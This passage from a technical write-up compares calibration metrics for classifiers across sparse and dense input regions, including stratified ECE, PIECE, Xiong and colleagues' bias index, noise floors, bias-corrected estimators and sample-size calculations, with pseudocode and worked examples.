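Yuksekgonul and colleagues use five strata of equal size, with ten confidence bins of equal width in each. The procedure is the same for neighbour distance. In the pseudocode below, each input has a confidence `c`, a neighbour distance `d`, and a number `a` that is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if wrong. `ECE(S, M)` is the ordinary ECE of the inputs in stratum `S`, computed with `M` confidence bins.

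```
sort the test set by d and cut it into K strata of equal size
for each stratum S:
    print size(S), mean(c in S), mean(a in S)
    print mean(c in S) - mean(a in S)        # signed gap
    print ECE(S, M)
```

In the example, both strata have a mean confidence of 0.75. Accuracy is 0.80 in the dense stratum and 0.68 in the sparse one, so their signed gaps are −0.05 and +0.07. ECE is 0.05 in the dense stratum and 0.07 in the sparse one, both far above the 0.01 for the whole test set.

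The signed gap, a stratum's mean confidence minus its accuracy, does not depend on the confidence bins. Adding up the signed gaps of all the bins, each weighted by its share of the stratum's inputs, gives the same value wherever the bin edges lie. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that the absolute value of the signed gap never exceeds ECE. If it is smaller than ECE, the model is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

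Together, the ECE and the signed gap also give the sizes of the overconfident and underconfident errors. In a stratum with an ECE of 0.07 and a signed gap of +0.03, the overconfident bins contribute (0.07 + 0.03)/2 = 0.05 and the underconfident ones (0.07 − 0.03)/2 = 0.02. *V-ECE* estimates the same two parts without bins, using a method that also works for models with many classes if one considers only the top answer.

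Some of the stratified results in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' paper show how calibration varies with class frequency rather than density. For datasets in which some classes are much more common than others, they form the strata by "class atypicality", which is minus the logarithm of a class's share of the training data.

### PIECE

PIECE divides the test set first by confidence and then by density. Xiong and colleagues use 15 confidence bins and split each into 10 proximity bins, with equal numbers of inputs per bin at each step. The pseudocode sorts by neighbour distance rather than proximity, which gives the same bins.

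```
sort the test set by c and cut it into 15 bins of equal size
PIECE = 0
for each confidence bin B:
    sort B by d and cut it into 10 cells of equal size
    for each cell G:
        gap = mean(c in G) - mean(a in G)
        PIECE = PIECE + size(G)/n * |gap|
```

The example has two confidence levels and two density levels, so it has four cells instead of 150. Each cell holds a quarter of the inputs, and the absolute gaps are 0.04, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.08. PIECE is their average, 0.06, which is six times ECE.

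At population level, that is, with unlimited data and exact values of confidence and proximity instead of bins, PIECE can never be smaller than ECE. Let $C$ be the confidence, $D$ the proximity, and $A$ the indicator that the answer is right. The signed gap among inputs with a given confidence and proximity is

$$g(C, D) = C - \mathbb{E}[A \mid C, D]$$

PIECE is the average of $|g(C,D)|$ over all inputs. ECE uses the gap among all inputs with a given confidence, which is the average of $g$ over their proximities. The absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values, so

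$$\bigl|\,C - \mathbb{E}[A \mid C]\,\bigr| = \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[g(C,D) \mid C]\,\bigr| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|g(C,D)|\;\big|\; C\,\bigr]$$

Averaging both sides over all confidences gives ECE ≤ PIECE.

ECE and PIECE are equal when, at every confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy has the same sign at all proximities or is zero. For example, a model that is overconfident by 0.02 on the dense half of the inputs and by 0.20 on the sparse half, at every confidence, has an ECE of 0.11 and a PIECE of 0.11. The difference between PIECE and ECE therefore measures how much gaps of opposite sign cancel in ECE, and it can be zero even when calibration differs between sparse and dense regions.

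Like ECE, PIECE weights each cell by its share of the inputs, so it can be low even when a small group has large errors. Computing the error separately in each stratum makes such errors easier to detect. Suppose a model is overconfident by 0.2 on 5% of the inputs, all in the sparsest tenth, and perfectly calibrated on the rest. PIECE is 0.01, but the signed gap in the sparsest tenth is 0.1. In the sparsest fifth, the gap would be only 0.05, which is a reason to use more strata when the test set is large enough.

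The inequality also holds exactly in a finite test set if ECE and PIECE use the same confidence bins, because splitting a bin never lowers its contribution. Even a random split can raise it, so a PIECE above ECE is not by itself evidence that density matters. If ECE uses other bins, such as ten of equal width, the difference between the two measures reflects the choice of bins as well as density, and PIECE can be lower than ECE.

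PIECE divides inputs by proximity separately in each confidence bin, so "sparse" has a different meaning from one bin to the next. The sparsest tenth of the most confident inputs may have closer neighbours than the average input in a low-confidence bin. PIECE therefore can't be broken down into separate errors for the sparse and dense regions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also draw a grid of confidence against atypicality, with the signed gap in each cell, but they use the same atypicality cuts at every confidence level. Each column therefore covers the same range of atypicality throughout, though the cells are unequal in size and some may be nearly empty.

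*Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) describes a trade-off in choosing the number of cells for groups with similar confidence and different density. Narrower density bins contain more similar inputs but fewer of them, so chance has more effect on each bin. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) sets the number of equal-count confidence bins for a sample of $n$ inputs to $n/25$, rounded down, with a maximum of 15, so each bin has at least 25 inputs. The same minimum would require 3,750 test inputs for the 150 cells of PIECE. Even then, the measured accuracy of a cell whose true accuracy is 0.8 would typically be off by about 0.08, which is more than most of the gaps in the example.

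Lane treats PIECE as a case of a more general measure, the partitioned calibration error, which allows any grouping of the inputs and can average the error over several groupings. One could therefore handle uncertainty about the density score by computing PIECE for several layers or values of $K$ and reporting the average next to the separate values.

### The bias index

Strata of different density usually differ in confidence. A network tends to assign lower confidence to inputs unlike its training data, so the dense stratum will have more predictions near 1 and the sparse stratum will have more in the middle of the range. Calibration error often varies with confidence, so the difference in confidence alone can make the error differ between strata.

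Suppose a model gives every input a confidence of either 0.6 or 0.95, and at any density it is overconfident by 0.10 at 0.6 and calibrated at 0.95. If 90% of dense inputs and 50% of sparse inputs get 0.95, the signed gap is 0.01 in the dense stratum and 0.05 in the sparse one. Someone who uses the model on sparse inputs does face a larger error, but only because more of those inputs get 0.6. Once the confidence is known, density doesn't help predict the error, and lowering every 0.6 to 0.5 would correct both strata.

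At a confidence of 0.98, accuracy can exceed confidence by at most 0.02, but it can fall short by as much as 0.98. A dense stratum made up of very confident predictions therefore can't show much underconfidence.

Xiong and colleagues' bias index removes most of this difference by comparing inputs with similar confidence. They divide the test set into fifths by proximity and keep only the densest and sparsest. They then pair each input in either fifth with the input in the other whose confidence is closest, and discard any pair whose confidences differ by more than 0.05. The bias index is the accuracy of the matched dense inputs minus that of the matched sparse inputs.

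```
dense  = the fifth of the test set with the smallest d
sparse = the fifth of the test set with the largest d
pairs  = empty list
for each input s in sparse:
    h = the input in dense whose c is closest to that of s
    if |c of h - c of s| <= 0.05: add (h, s) to pairs
for each input h in dense:
    s = the input in sparse whose c is closest to that of h
    if |c of h - c of s| <= 0.05: add (h, s) to pairs
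bias index = mean(a of h over pairs) - mean(a of s over pairs)
compare the two lists of a with a rank-sum test
```

The example has only two density levels, so the dense and sparse halves take the place of the outer fifths. Every input has an exact match, and the matched accuracies are 0.80 and 0.68, so the bias index is 0.12. This is also the difference between the two signed gaps, 0.07 − (−0.05). For any two groups,

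$$\text{acc}_{\text{dense}} - \text{acc}_{\text{sparse}} = (\text{gap}_{\text{sparse}} - \text{gap}_{\text{dense}}) + (\text{conf}_{\text{dense}} - \text{conf}_{\text{sparse}})$$

Matching makes the difference in mean confidence between the dense and sparse groups small, but not always zero. If the model's confidence is on average 0.03 higher for the dense member of each pair, the bias index will be 0.03 even if the model is perfectly calibrated in both regions. Subtracting the difference in mean confidence from the index corrects for this.

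The Wilcoxon rank-sum test pools the results of two groups, ranks them, and checks whether one group's ranks are higher than chance would explain. Each answer is either right or wrong, so there are only two distinct ranks, and the test amounts to comparing two proportions. With 500 inputs in each group, a difference of 0.12 is about 4.3 standard errors, which would almost never occur by chance.

The test assumes that the results are independent, but matching can make them dependent. In the example, searching in both directions produces 1,000 pairs from 1,000 inputs, so each input appears twice on average. Passing all the pairs to the test would give about 6.1 standard errors from the same data. It is safer to use each input only once, or to redo the matching on many resampled test sets and measure how much the index varies.

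Matching also discards a lot of data. It leaves out the middle three fifths of the test set and drops any input in the outer fifths that has no partner. The inputs dropped for lack of a partner are not a random selection. For example, if few dense inputs have a confidence below 0.4, many of the sparse inputs below 0.4 will go unmatched, even though the model may be at its worst there.

The dense inputs that are matched at low confidence may also be unusual. The model may have low confidence in them because two answers fit, as with the picture that could be a hog or a comic book, while it has low confidence in their sparse partners because they are unfamiliar. The bias index describes the range of confidence that both regions share, so it may not hold for the sparse region as a whole.

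The index also does not measure calibration in either region. If the accuracies are 0.80 and 0.68, the index is 0.12 regardless of the matched confidence. At a confidence of 0.75, the model is underconfident in the first region and overconfident in the second, while at 0.85 it is overconfident in both.

### Why the sign matters

If the model is instead overconfident everywhere, with gaps of the same size as before, accuracy in the dense region falls to 0.86 at confidence 0.9 and to 0.54 at confidence 0.6, while accuracy in the sparse region stays the same.

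| Measure | Original model | Overconfident everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all inputs | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| ECE, dense stratum | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ECE, sparse stratum | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| PIECE | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Signed gap, dense stratum | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Signed gap, sparse stratum | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Bias index | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The two models need different treatment, but neither PIECE nor the ECE of the strata distinguishes them. Lowering all the confidences would remove most of the error in the second model. In the original model, it would improve calibration on the sparse inputs and worsen it on the dense ones. The signed gaps show this difference.

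A signed gap for the whole test set can miss miscalibration in parts of it. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty, reports a signed version of ECE alongside the ordinary one. The two were usually almost equal in size, which the paper attributes to most models being either overconfident or underconfident on nearly all predictions. Comparing the two can only detect errors that cancel between confidence bins. In the four-cell example, the signed gap over all inputs is +0.01 and ECE is 0.01, yet the model is underconfident on half of the inputs.

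A signed gap near zero can mean either that the model is well calibrated or that overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out, so *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) recommends using it alongside ECE. The same applies inside each stratum. The direction of subtraction should also be stated, because conventions differ. Positive values mean underconfidence in Lane's review and in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues subtract accuracy from confidence, as we do here, so positive values mean overconfidence.

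### Equal-count and equal-width groups

One can divide both the density score and the confidence into groups with equal numbers of inputs or into intervals of equal width. For density, equal counts are usually better because neighbour distances often have a long tail, so the last of five equal-width intervals might hold only a handful of inputs. Strata of equal size also make ECE values easier to compare, because ECE tends to be too high in small samples. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) explains that this happens because taking absolute values makes chance errors in both directions count as positive.

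The drawback of equal-sized groups is that every test set has a sparsest fifth, even if all its inputs are ordinary. The sparsest fifths of two test sets may therefore lie at quite different distances from the reference data. To compare test sets, or to follow a model over time, one can compute the cutoff distances on one dataset and apply them to the others, as long as the model and the reference set stay the same.

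The choice is less clear for confidence bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) compared equal-width and equal-count bins in simulations based on the outputs of real image classifiers, and found that equal-count bins generally gave estimates closer to the true error. It also found that the best number of bins changes with the sample size, which is another reason to give strata the same number of inputs.

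Modern classifiers often have confidences bunched near 1. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) tested a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found nearly 92% of its confidences between 0.9 and 1. With ten equal-width bins, almost the whole test set falls into one bin. ECE is then close to the absolute value of the signed gap, and a confidence of 0.91 is grouped with one of 0.999. Fifteen equal-count bins would divide the crowded top of the range finely, but the lowest bin would cover most of the range below 0.9, and errors at different confidences could cancel inside it.

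Equal-count bins work poorly when many inputs have the same confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of each model's replies, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 in 68% of cases. If its replies are split into 15 equal-count bins, about ten bins contain only the value 100. Which inputs go into which of these bins depends on how the program breaks ties, often by their order in the file. If the file is sorted by subject, the bins will group inputs by subject instead of confidence, and ECE will reflect differences between subjects.

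Keeping inputs with the same stated confidence together solves the problem and also simplifies the comparison by density. For example, one can split all the replies with a stated confidence of 100 into dense and sparse halves and compare their accuracies directly, without any matching.

### The top answer or every class

All three measures use only the model's top answer and its confidence. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, distinguishes this "confidence calibration" from classwise calibration, which is checked for each class separately. For example, of all the inputs to which a model gives a 10% chance of being melanoma, a tenth should be melanoma, whether or not melanoma was the top answer. Neither kind guarantees the other, although the survey describes classwise calibration without confidence calibration as rare.

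Whether calibration is measured on the model's top answers or class by class can change which method looks better. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) cites earlier work in which temperature scaling did better than vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately, on top answers but worse class by class.

To measure classwise calibration by density, one replaces the confidence with the probability given to a particular class, and accuracy with the share of inputs that belong to that class, then repeats the calculation for every class. This is worthwhile when unlikely answers affect decisions, as a 10% chance of cancer would. It is practical with three classes, but with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, PIECE would need 150,000 cells. Most of the probabilities would also be so close to zero that their errors would be tiny, and averaging over so many of them would hide the larger errors.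 With many classes, it is more practical to measure calibration only for the top answer, perhaps with separate results for a few important classes.

As an intermediate option, Gupta and Ramdas group predictions by both confidence and predicted class. In their example, a model predicts a disease for each patient with confidence 0.6. It is right for 20% of the patients it assigns to one disease and 100% of those it assigns to another. ECE is 0, but the error within each predicted disease is 0.4. They prove that grouping by predicted class as well as confidence can never lower the measured error, by the argument given above for PIECE with class in place of proximity.

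The effect also appeared in ResNet-50. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence and accuracy nearly agreed overall, but accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another. Across four networks on CIFAR-10, taking the predicted class into account often made the measured error two to three times as large. A density split can reflect these differences by accident if the inputs predicted to be in one class lie mostly in the sparse region. Listing the most common predicted classes in each stratum helps to check for this.

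Lane and *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* use "top-label calibration" to mean calibration of the top answer's confidence, while Gupta and Ramdas use it to mean calibration within each predicted class.

### What a report should state

The main part of a report is a table with one row for each stratum and one for the whole test set. For the four-cell example, the table would look like this:

| Stratum | Inputs | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | ECE |
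|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 500 | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sparse | 500 | 0.75 | 0.68 | +0.07 | 0.07 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.74 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The table should include the mean confidence in each stratum, because it shows whether the strata are comparable. Each number in the table also needs a measure of its uncertainty. A plot of accuracy against confidence, with separate lines for the dense and sparse strata, shows the confidence levels at which their accuracy differs.

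Readers also need enough detail to repeat the calculation:

- the density score, including the feature space, the reference set, the formula and the number of neighbours
- the number of strata, how the authors cut them, and whether they fixed these choices before looking at the errors
- the number and type of confidence bins, and the treatment of tied confidences
- whether the figures concern the top answer, each class, or each predicted class, and which sign means overconfidence
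- for PIECE, the number of cells and an ECE computed with the same confidence bins
- for the bias index, the share of each outer fifth that found a match, the mean confidence of the two matched groups, and whether the matching used any input more than once

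## Telling a real difference from sampling noise

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 inputs a confidence of 0.8. It should be right on about 80 of them, but by chance it may be right on 77 in one sample and 84 in another. The signed gaps are +0.03 and −0.04, and over many samples these gaps average to zero. ECE uses the absolute values, so its average over many samples is above zero even though the model has no calibration error.

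*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* calls this "folding" bias, because taking the absolute value folds negative gaps onto positive ones. The bias is largest where the true error is small compared with the noise. In the paper's example, a true error of 0.010 at one confidence level is estimated as 0.025 on average, while a true error of 0.045 at another is estimated as 0.047. Splitting a test set by density leaves fewer inputs in each bin, which increases the noise and therefore the bias.

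### The noise floor

Take a cell of $n$ inputs to which the model gives confidence $p$ and on which it is right with probability $p$. The measured accuracy varies around $p$ with standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so the signed gap $g$ varies around zero by the same amount. Unless $n$ is very small, the gap roughly follows a normal distribution, and its average absolute value is

$$\mathbb{E}|g| = 2\int_0^\infty \frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-g^2/2\sigma^2}\,dg = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

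This is the noise floor of the cell, the error that a perfectly calibrated model shows there on average. In percentage points, it comes to:

| Accuracy | 50 inputs | 167 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.90 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.80 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.60 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

For a test set of $N$ inputs split into $G$ cells of equal size, the floor of the total is the average of the cells' floors, about $0.80\,s\sqrt{G/N}$, where $s$ is the average of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Splitting each of 15 confidence bins into 10 by density multiplies the floor by $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2, whether or not density is related to calibration.

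Binning also biases the measured error downward, because errors at different confidences can cancel inside a bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* constructs a case in which the binned error is 0 with unlimited data while the true error is at least 0.49. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) makes the same criticism of the squared version of ECE and proposes a rank-based measure instead. Using more bins reduces this bias but raises the noise floor, so when the measured error grows with the number of bins, the finer bins may be exposing real errors or adding noise.

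### The floor is higher in sparse regions

Models are usually less accurate in sparse regions, and $p(1-p)$ grows as accuracy falls towards 0.5. With 167 inputs per bin, sampling noise alone gives a perfectly calibrated model an error of about 1.1 points where its accuracy is 0.97 and 3.0 points where it is 0.60. A chart of ECE by density can therefore rise steadily towards the sparse end even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Equal-sized strata don't prevent this, because they equalise $n$ but not $p(1-p)$.

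In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) argue that a calibration measure for comparing groups should not depend on how well the model separates positive from negative cases in each group. Ordinary ECE fails this requirement in small samples. A model that separates cases well gives more probabilities near 0 or 1, where there is less sampling noise, so it gets a lower ECE even if its calibration is no better.

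A difference in group size alone can make calibration look worse for the smaller group. In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect malignant skin lesions in photographs. About 20 times as many photographs came from light-skinned patients as from dark-skinned patients. Several calibration measures were significantly worse for the dark-skinned group, but the differences disappeared when the researchers cut the larger group down to the size of the smaller one.

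A smaller sample also makes real differences harder to detect, so this result alone doesn't prove that the original differences were spurious. Ricci Lara and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which they knew the true probabilities. For a perfectly calibrated model, ECE was significantly higher on a tenth of the data than on all of it, while for a badly miscalibrated model the sample size mattered much less. They warn that sample size distorts ECE most for recalibrated models, because these have little real error left. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) recommends unbiased estimators or test sets of equal size for all groups. Only unbiased estimators are enough for strata that differ in accuracy.

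The noise floor matters little when calibration error is large. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, using ten bins, measured an ECE of 0.078 in the most atypical fifth of ImageNet. If that fifth held only 5,000 images, the floor would be at most 0.018.

### Published PIECE values and their floors

Xiong and colleagues average PIECE, computed with 150 cells, over five random splits of the held-out data into a calibration set and a test set. They test on 25,000 images from ImageNet and on 5,000 from ImageNet-LT, a version in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. They don't report noise floors, so we calculated the ones in this table ourselves. PIECE and the floors are in percentage points.

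| | ImageNet, ViT network | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| Images per cell | 167 | 33 |
| Assumed average of √(p(1−p)) | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.30 |
| Noise floor | 1.2 to 1.9 | 3.5 to 4.1 |
| PIECE without density correction | 2.00 | 3.84, after temperature scaling |
| PIECE with density correction | 1.75 | 3.85, after temperature scaling |

The least certain part of the calculation is the average of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, because it depends on confidences that the paper does not list. The average would be 0.4 if accuracy were 0.8 in every cell, but it is lower for a network with many confidences near 1. For example, it is 0.29 if accuracy is 0.98 in half of the cells and 0.75 in the other half. The published PIECE values also limit how high the average can be, since a measured PIECE should not lie far below its floor. On ImageNet-LT, an average above 0.28 would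 put the floor above the published value of 3.84, so the upper end of the range is less likely than the lower.

The corrected ViT score of 1.75 lies within the range of the floor, so a perfectly calibrated model could have produced it. A model with real errors could have produced it too. If every cell has the same noise $\sigma$ and a true error of size $e$, the average measured error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-e^2/2\sigma^2} + e\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{e}{\sigma}\right)-1\right]$$

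where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and the first $e$ in the exponential is Euler's number. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* uses this formula to work back from a measured error to a true one. For a measured PIECE of 1.75, the true error is zero if the average of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 0.28, about 1.0 point if it is 0.25, and about 1.5 points if it is 0.20.

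The ImageNet-LT scores are even less conclusive. With an average of 0.25, a true error of 2 points in every cell would raise PIECE only from 3.5 to 3.8. The near-identical scores of 3.84 and 3.85 could mean that temperature scaling left no density-related error, or that it left some and the density correction failed to remove it. They could also mean that the correction removed some errors and introduced others of about the same size.

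PIECE is also higher than ECE on ImageNet-LT after temperature scaling, where ECE with 15 equal-count bins was 2.06 and PIECE was 1.78 points higher. This difference is not evidence of cancellation between dense and sparse inputs, because sampling noise alone would produce a larger one. A perfectly calibrated model would score about 1.1 to 1.3 on ECE with 15 cells and 3.5 to 4.1 on PIECE with 150, a difference of 2.4 to 2.8 points.

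Large changes are still informative. On ImageNet-LT, PIECE was 7.92 before any recalibration, far above the floor, so the drop to 3.84 after temperature scaling is a real improvement. The smaller drop for ViT, from 2.00 to 1.75, is probably real too, because both scores come from the same images and have nearly the same floor, so much of the noise cancels. Xiong and colleagues mark the drop as statistically significant over the five splits, but the splits share images, so the result looks more certain than it is.

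### Signed gaps with intervals

The simplest remedy is to use each stratum's signed gap instead of its absolute value. The signed gap has no folding bias. Its standard error is the standard deviation of confidence minus correctness across the stratum's inputs, divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

In the four-cell example with 500 dense and 500 sparse inputs, the standard errors of the gaps are 0.017 and 0.020. The 95% intervals (±1.96 standard errors) run from −0.08 to −0.02 in the dense stratum and from +0.03 to +0.11 in the sparse one. The difference between the gaps is 0.12, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.17. Reporting this last interval is better than checking whether the first two overlap, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant.

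Finding errors that cancel between confidence levels within a stratum still requires an unsigned measure and some way to allow for its floor.

### Simulating a calibrated model

Anyone who has the model's confidences can compute the floor without assuming an average for $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Gopalan and Hu describe calibration as a form of indistinguishability. A model is perfectly calibrated if pairing its predictions with the real outcomes gives the same distribution as pairing them with outcomes drawn from the predicted probabilities. This suggests testing the model by comparing the real error with the errors of simulated outcomes. In the pseudocode, `c` is an input's confidence, `d` its neighbour distance and `a` its result, as before.

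```
observed = PIECE(c, d, a)
repeat 1000 times:
    for each input: a_sim = 1 with probability c, otherwise 0
    add PIECE(c, d, a_sim) to the list sims
floor   = mean(sims)
p-value = (1 + number of sims >= observed) / 1001
```

The simulation keeps the real confidences, distances and bins, so the floor reflects all of them. Applying the same procedure to the ECE of each stratum shows how much higher the floor is at the sparse end. The simulation treats the inputs as independent, so near-duplicates in the test set make the p-value too small.

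A low p-value shows only that the model is miscalibrated somewhere. A model that is overconfident by 5 points at every density would fail the test. Shuffling the neighbour distances among inputs with nearly the same confidence, while keeping the real results, tests whether density matters once confidence is known. If the real PIECE is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, the density split has added only noise. The groups of similar confidence must be narrow. Otherwise, the sparse inputs in a group will tend to have lower confidence than the dense ones, and shuffling will also break the link between density and confidence.

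Testing for an error and estimating its size are separate tasks. *T-Cal* (2022) applied calibration tests to recalibrated image classifiers and also computed a bias-corrected squared error for each. It found no clear relation between the size of the error and whether the classifier passed. With a large test set, a model with even a negligible error will fail the test, so a p-value should come with an estimate of the error's size.

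### Estimators that reduce the bias

The bias is easiest to remove from squared errors. If the true gap is $e$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared gap averages $e^2 + \sigma^2$, so one can subtract an estimate of $\sigma^2$. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* studies this debiased estimator, which comes from meteorology:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}^2 = \sum_{j} \frac{n_j}{N}\left[(\text{conf}_j-\text{acc}_j)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_j(1-\text{acc}_j)}{n_j-1}\right]$$

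Here $n_j$, conf and acc are the number of inputs, mean confidence and accuracy in cell $j$. In a cell of 167 inputs with mean confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.77, the squared gap is 0.00090 and the correction is 0.00107, so the cell contributes slightly less than zero. A 3-point gap in a cell this size is no larger than chance would typically produce.

The paper proves that the number of inputs needed to estimate the error grows with the square root of the number of cells (about 12 for 150 cells), not the number itself, because the remaining noise partly cancels across cells. Lane notes that the estimate can be negative. Squaring also gives large gaps more weight, so the estimate is not comparable with published ECE or PIECE values. Binning also remains a source of error. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that the average of such an estimator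 still differs from the true error when the model is miscalibrated.

For absolute errors, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proposes an approximate correction. The correction treats the measured accuracy in each bin as the true one, draws new accuracies around it, and subtracts the average increase in error. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the random draws with an integral, which is faster.

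This method corrects too little when the model is close to calibrated, because it treats the measured gap as real when it is mostly noise, and so underestimates the bias. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* instead proposes looking for the true errors that would produce the measured ones on average. The version that worked best multiplies all the measured errors by a single factor, which can be zero. In simulations of perfectly calibrated models, it reduced the average measured error from 0.0245 to 0.0083, compared with 0.0139 for the older correction. For miscalibrated models, it sometimes made individual estimates slightly less accurate.

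The paper also tested the methods on data from 40,830 heart attack patients. A model that predicts deaths within 30 days had a measured error of 0.0130 on samples of 500 patients, barely above the floor of 0.0120. On samples of 32,000, the measured error was 0.0044. The single-factor correction lowered the small-sample figure to 0.0067, which is much closer to 0.0044 but still too high.

The sweep estimator, from *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, limits noise by choosing the number of bins. It starts with a few equal-count bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It stops there because accuracy should rise with confidence, so a dip is probably due to chance. This works for the ECE of one stratum, but there is no such rule for how accuracy should vary across all the cells of PIECE.

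In that paper's simulations, the sweep estimator was less biased for typical miscalibrated networks and the debiased estimator was less biased for perfectly calibrated ones. This complicates a comparison by density, because the dense stratum may be well calibrated and the sparse one not. Using a different estimator for each stratum could itself create a difference, so reporting both estimators for both strata is safer. Petersen and colleagues apply the debiased formula with the number of bins chosen by the sweep.

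Peng, Alamzadeh and Ester, in *Better Calibration Error Estimation for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification*, replace fixed bins with overlapping neighbourhoods of predictions. They report that this balances overestimation and underestimation better than the debiased and sweep estimators do. However, *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) shows that smoothing still leaves a bias, because the variance of the smoothed accuracy estimate inflates the estimated squared calibration error.

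### Checking the direction on separate data

The most extensive recent comparison, *V-ECE*, tested 17 estimators on 176 two-class classifiers. It drew new labels from probabilities fitted to real data so that the true errors were known. Most estimators that used the same labels both to find the errors and to measure them overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials. Estimators that found the errors on one part of the data and measured them on another overestimated it in only 13% to 34%. Ordinary ECE with equal-count bins did about as well as the paper's default method on the absolute error, so the simple measure is not always a bad choice.

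To apply this approach to PIECE, we split the test set into two random halves and use the first to decide whether each cell is overconfident or underconfident. We then measure each cell's gap in the second half, counting it as positive if it has the same direction as in the first half and negative if it has the opposite direction. For a perfectly calibrated model, the directions found in the first half are random, so the total averages zero. For any other model, the total averages at most the true error, because choosing the wrong direction for a cell can only lower it.

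But the result can be far too low. In a cell with a true gap of 2 points, an accuracy of 0.8 and 83 inputs in each half, the first half gives the correct direction of the gap only 68% of the time, so the cell contributes an average of 0.7 points instead of 2. A total clearly above zero is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a total near zero is only weak evidence against it.

### Bootstrap intervals and multiple comparisons

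The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new test sets, with replacement, from the original one and recomputing the result on each. It works well for signed gaps. If several inputs come from the same patient or video, the resampling should draw whole patients or videos.

For ECE and PIECE, the bootstrap adds resampling noise to the noise already in the test set. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the variance of each cell's gap roughly doubles, and the average bootstrap value is about 1.4 times the floor. A cell with a floor of 3.0 points would average 4.3. The interval is therefore too high, and it never includes zero because every resampled value is positive. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* suggests applying a bias correction inside each bootstrap round, so that some rounds can return exactly zero. It does not establish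 how often such intervals would contain the true value.

Testing more strata also raises the chance of a false positive. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten tests a difference has to exceed 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. Xiong and colleagues tested 504 models for differences between dense and sparse images. Over 80% of the models had a significant result before this correction, and 72% did after it. A single comparison chosen in advance, such as the densest fifth against the sparsest, needs no correction.

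### How many inputs a comparison needs

Suppose the aim is to detect a difference of 5 points in signed gap between two strata, where accuracy is about 0.90 in the dense stratum and 0.70 in the sparse one. The number of inputs needed in each stratum is

$$n = \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{\delta^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the accuracies and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The value of $z_1$ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and $z_2$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.0025, or about 940 inputs per stratum.

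| Aim | Inputs per stratum | Test set split into halves | Test set split into fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points, 80% chance of detection | 940 | 1,900 | 4,700 |
| 5 points, 90% chance | 1,260 | 2,500 | 6,300 |
| 5 points, 80% chance, one of ten tests | 1,600 | 3,200 | 8,000 |
| 2 points, 80% chance | 5,900 | 11,800 | 29,400 |

Splitting the data into halves uses every input, but the difference between halves is usually smaller than between the outer fifths. If the signed gap changes steadily with density rank, a difference of 5 points between the outer fifths corresponds to only about 3.1 points between the halves. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 4,800 inputs in total, almost the same number as with fifths.

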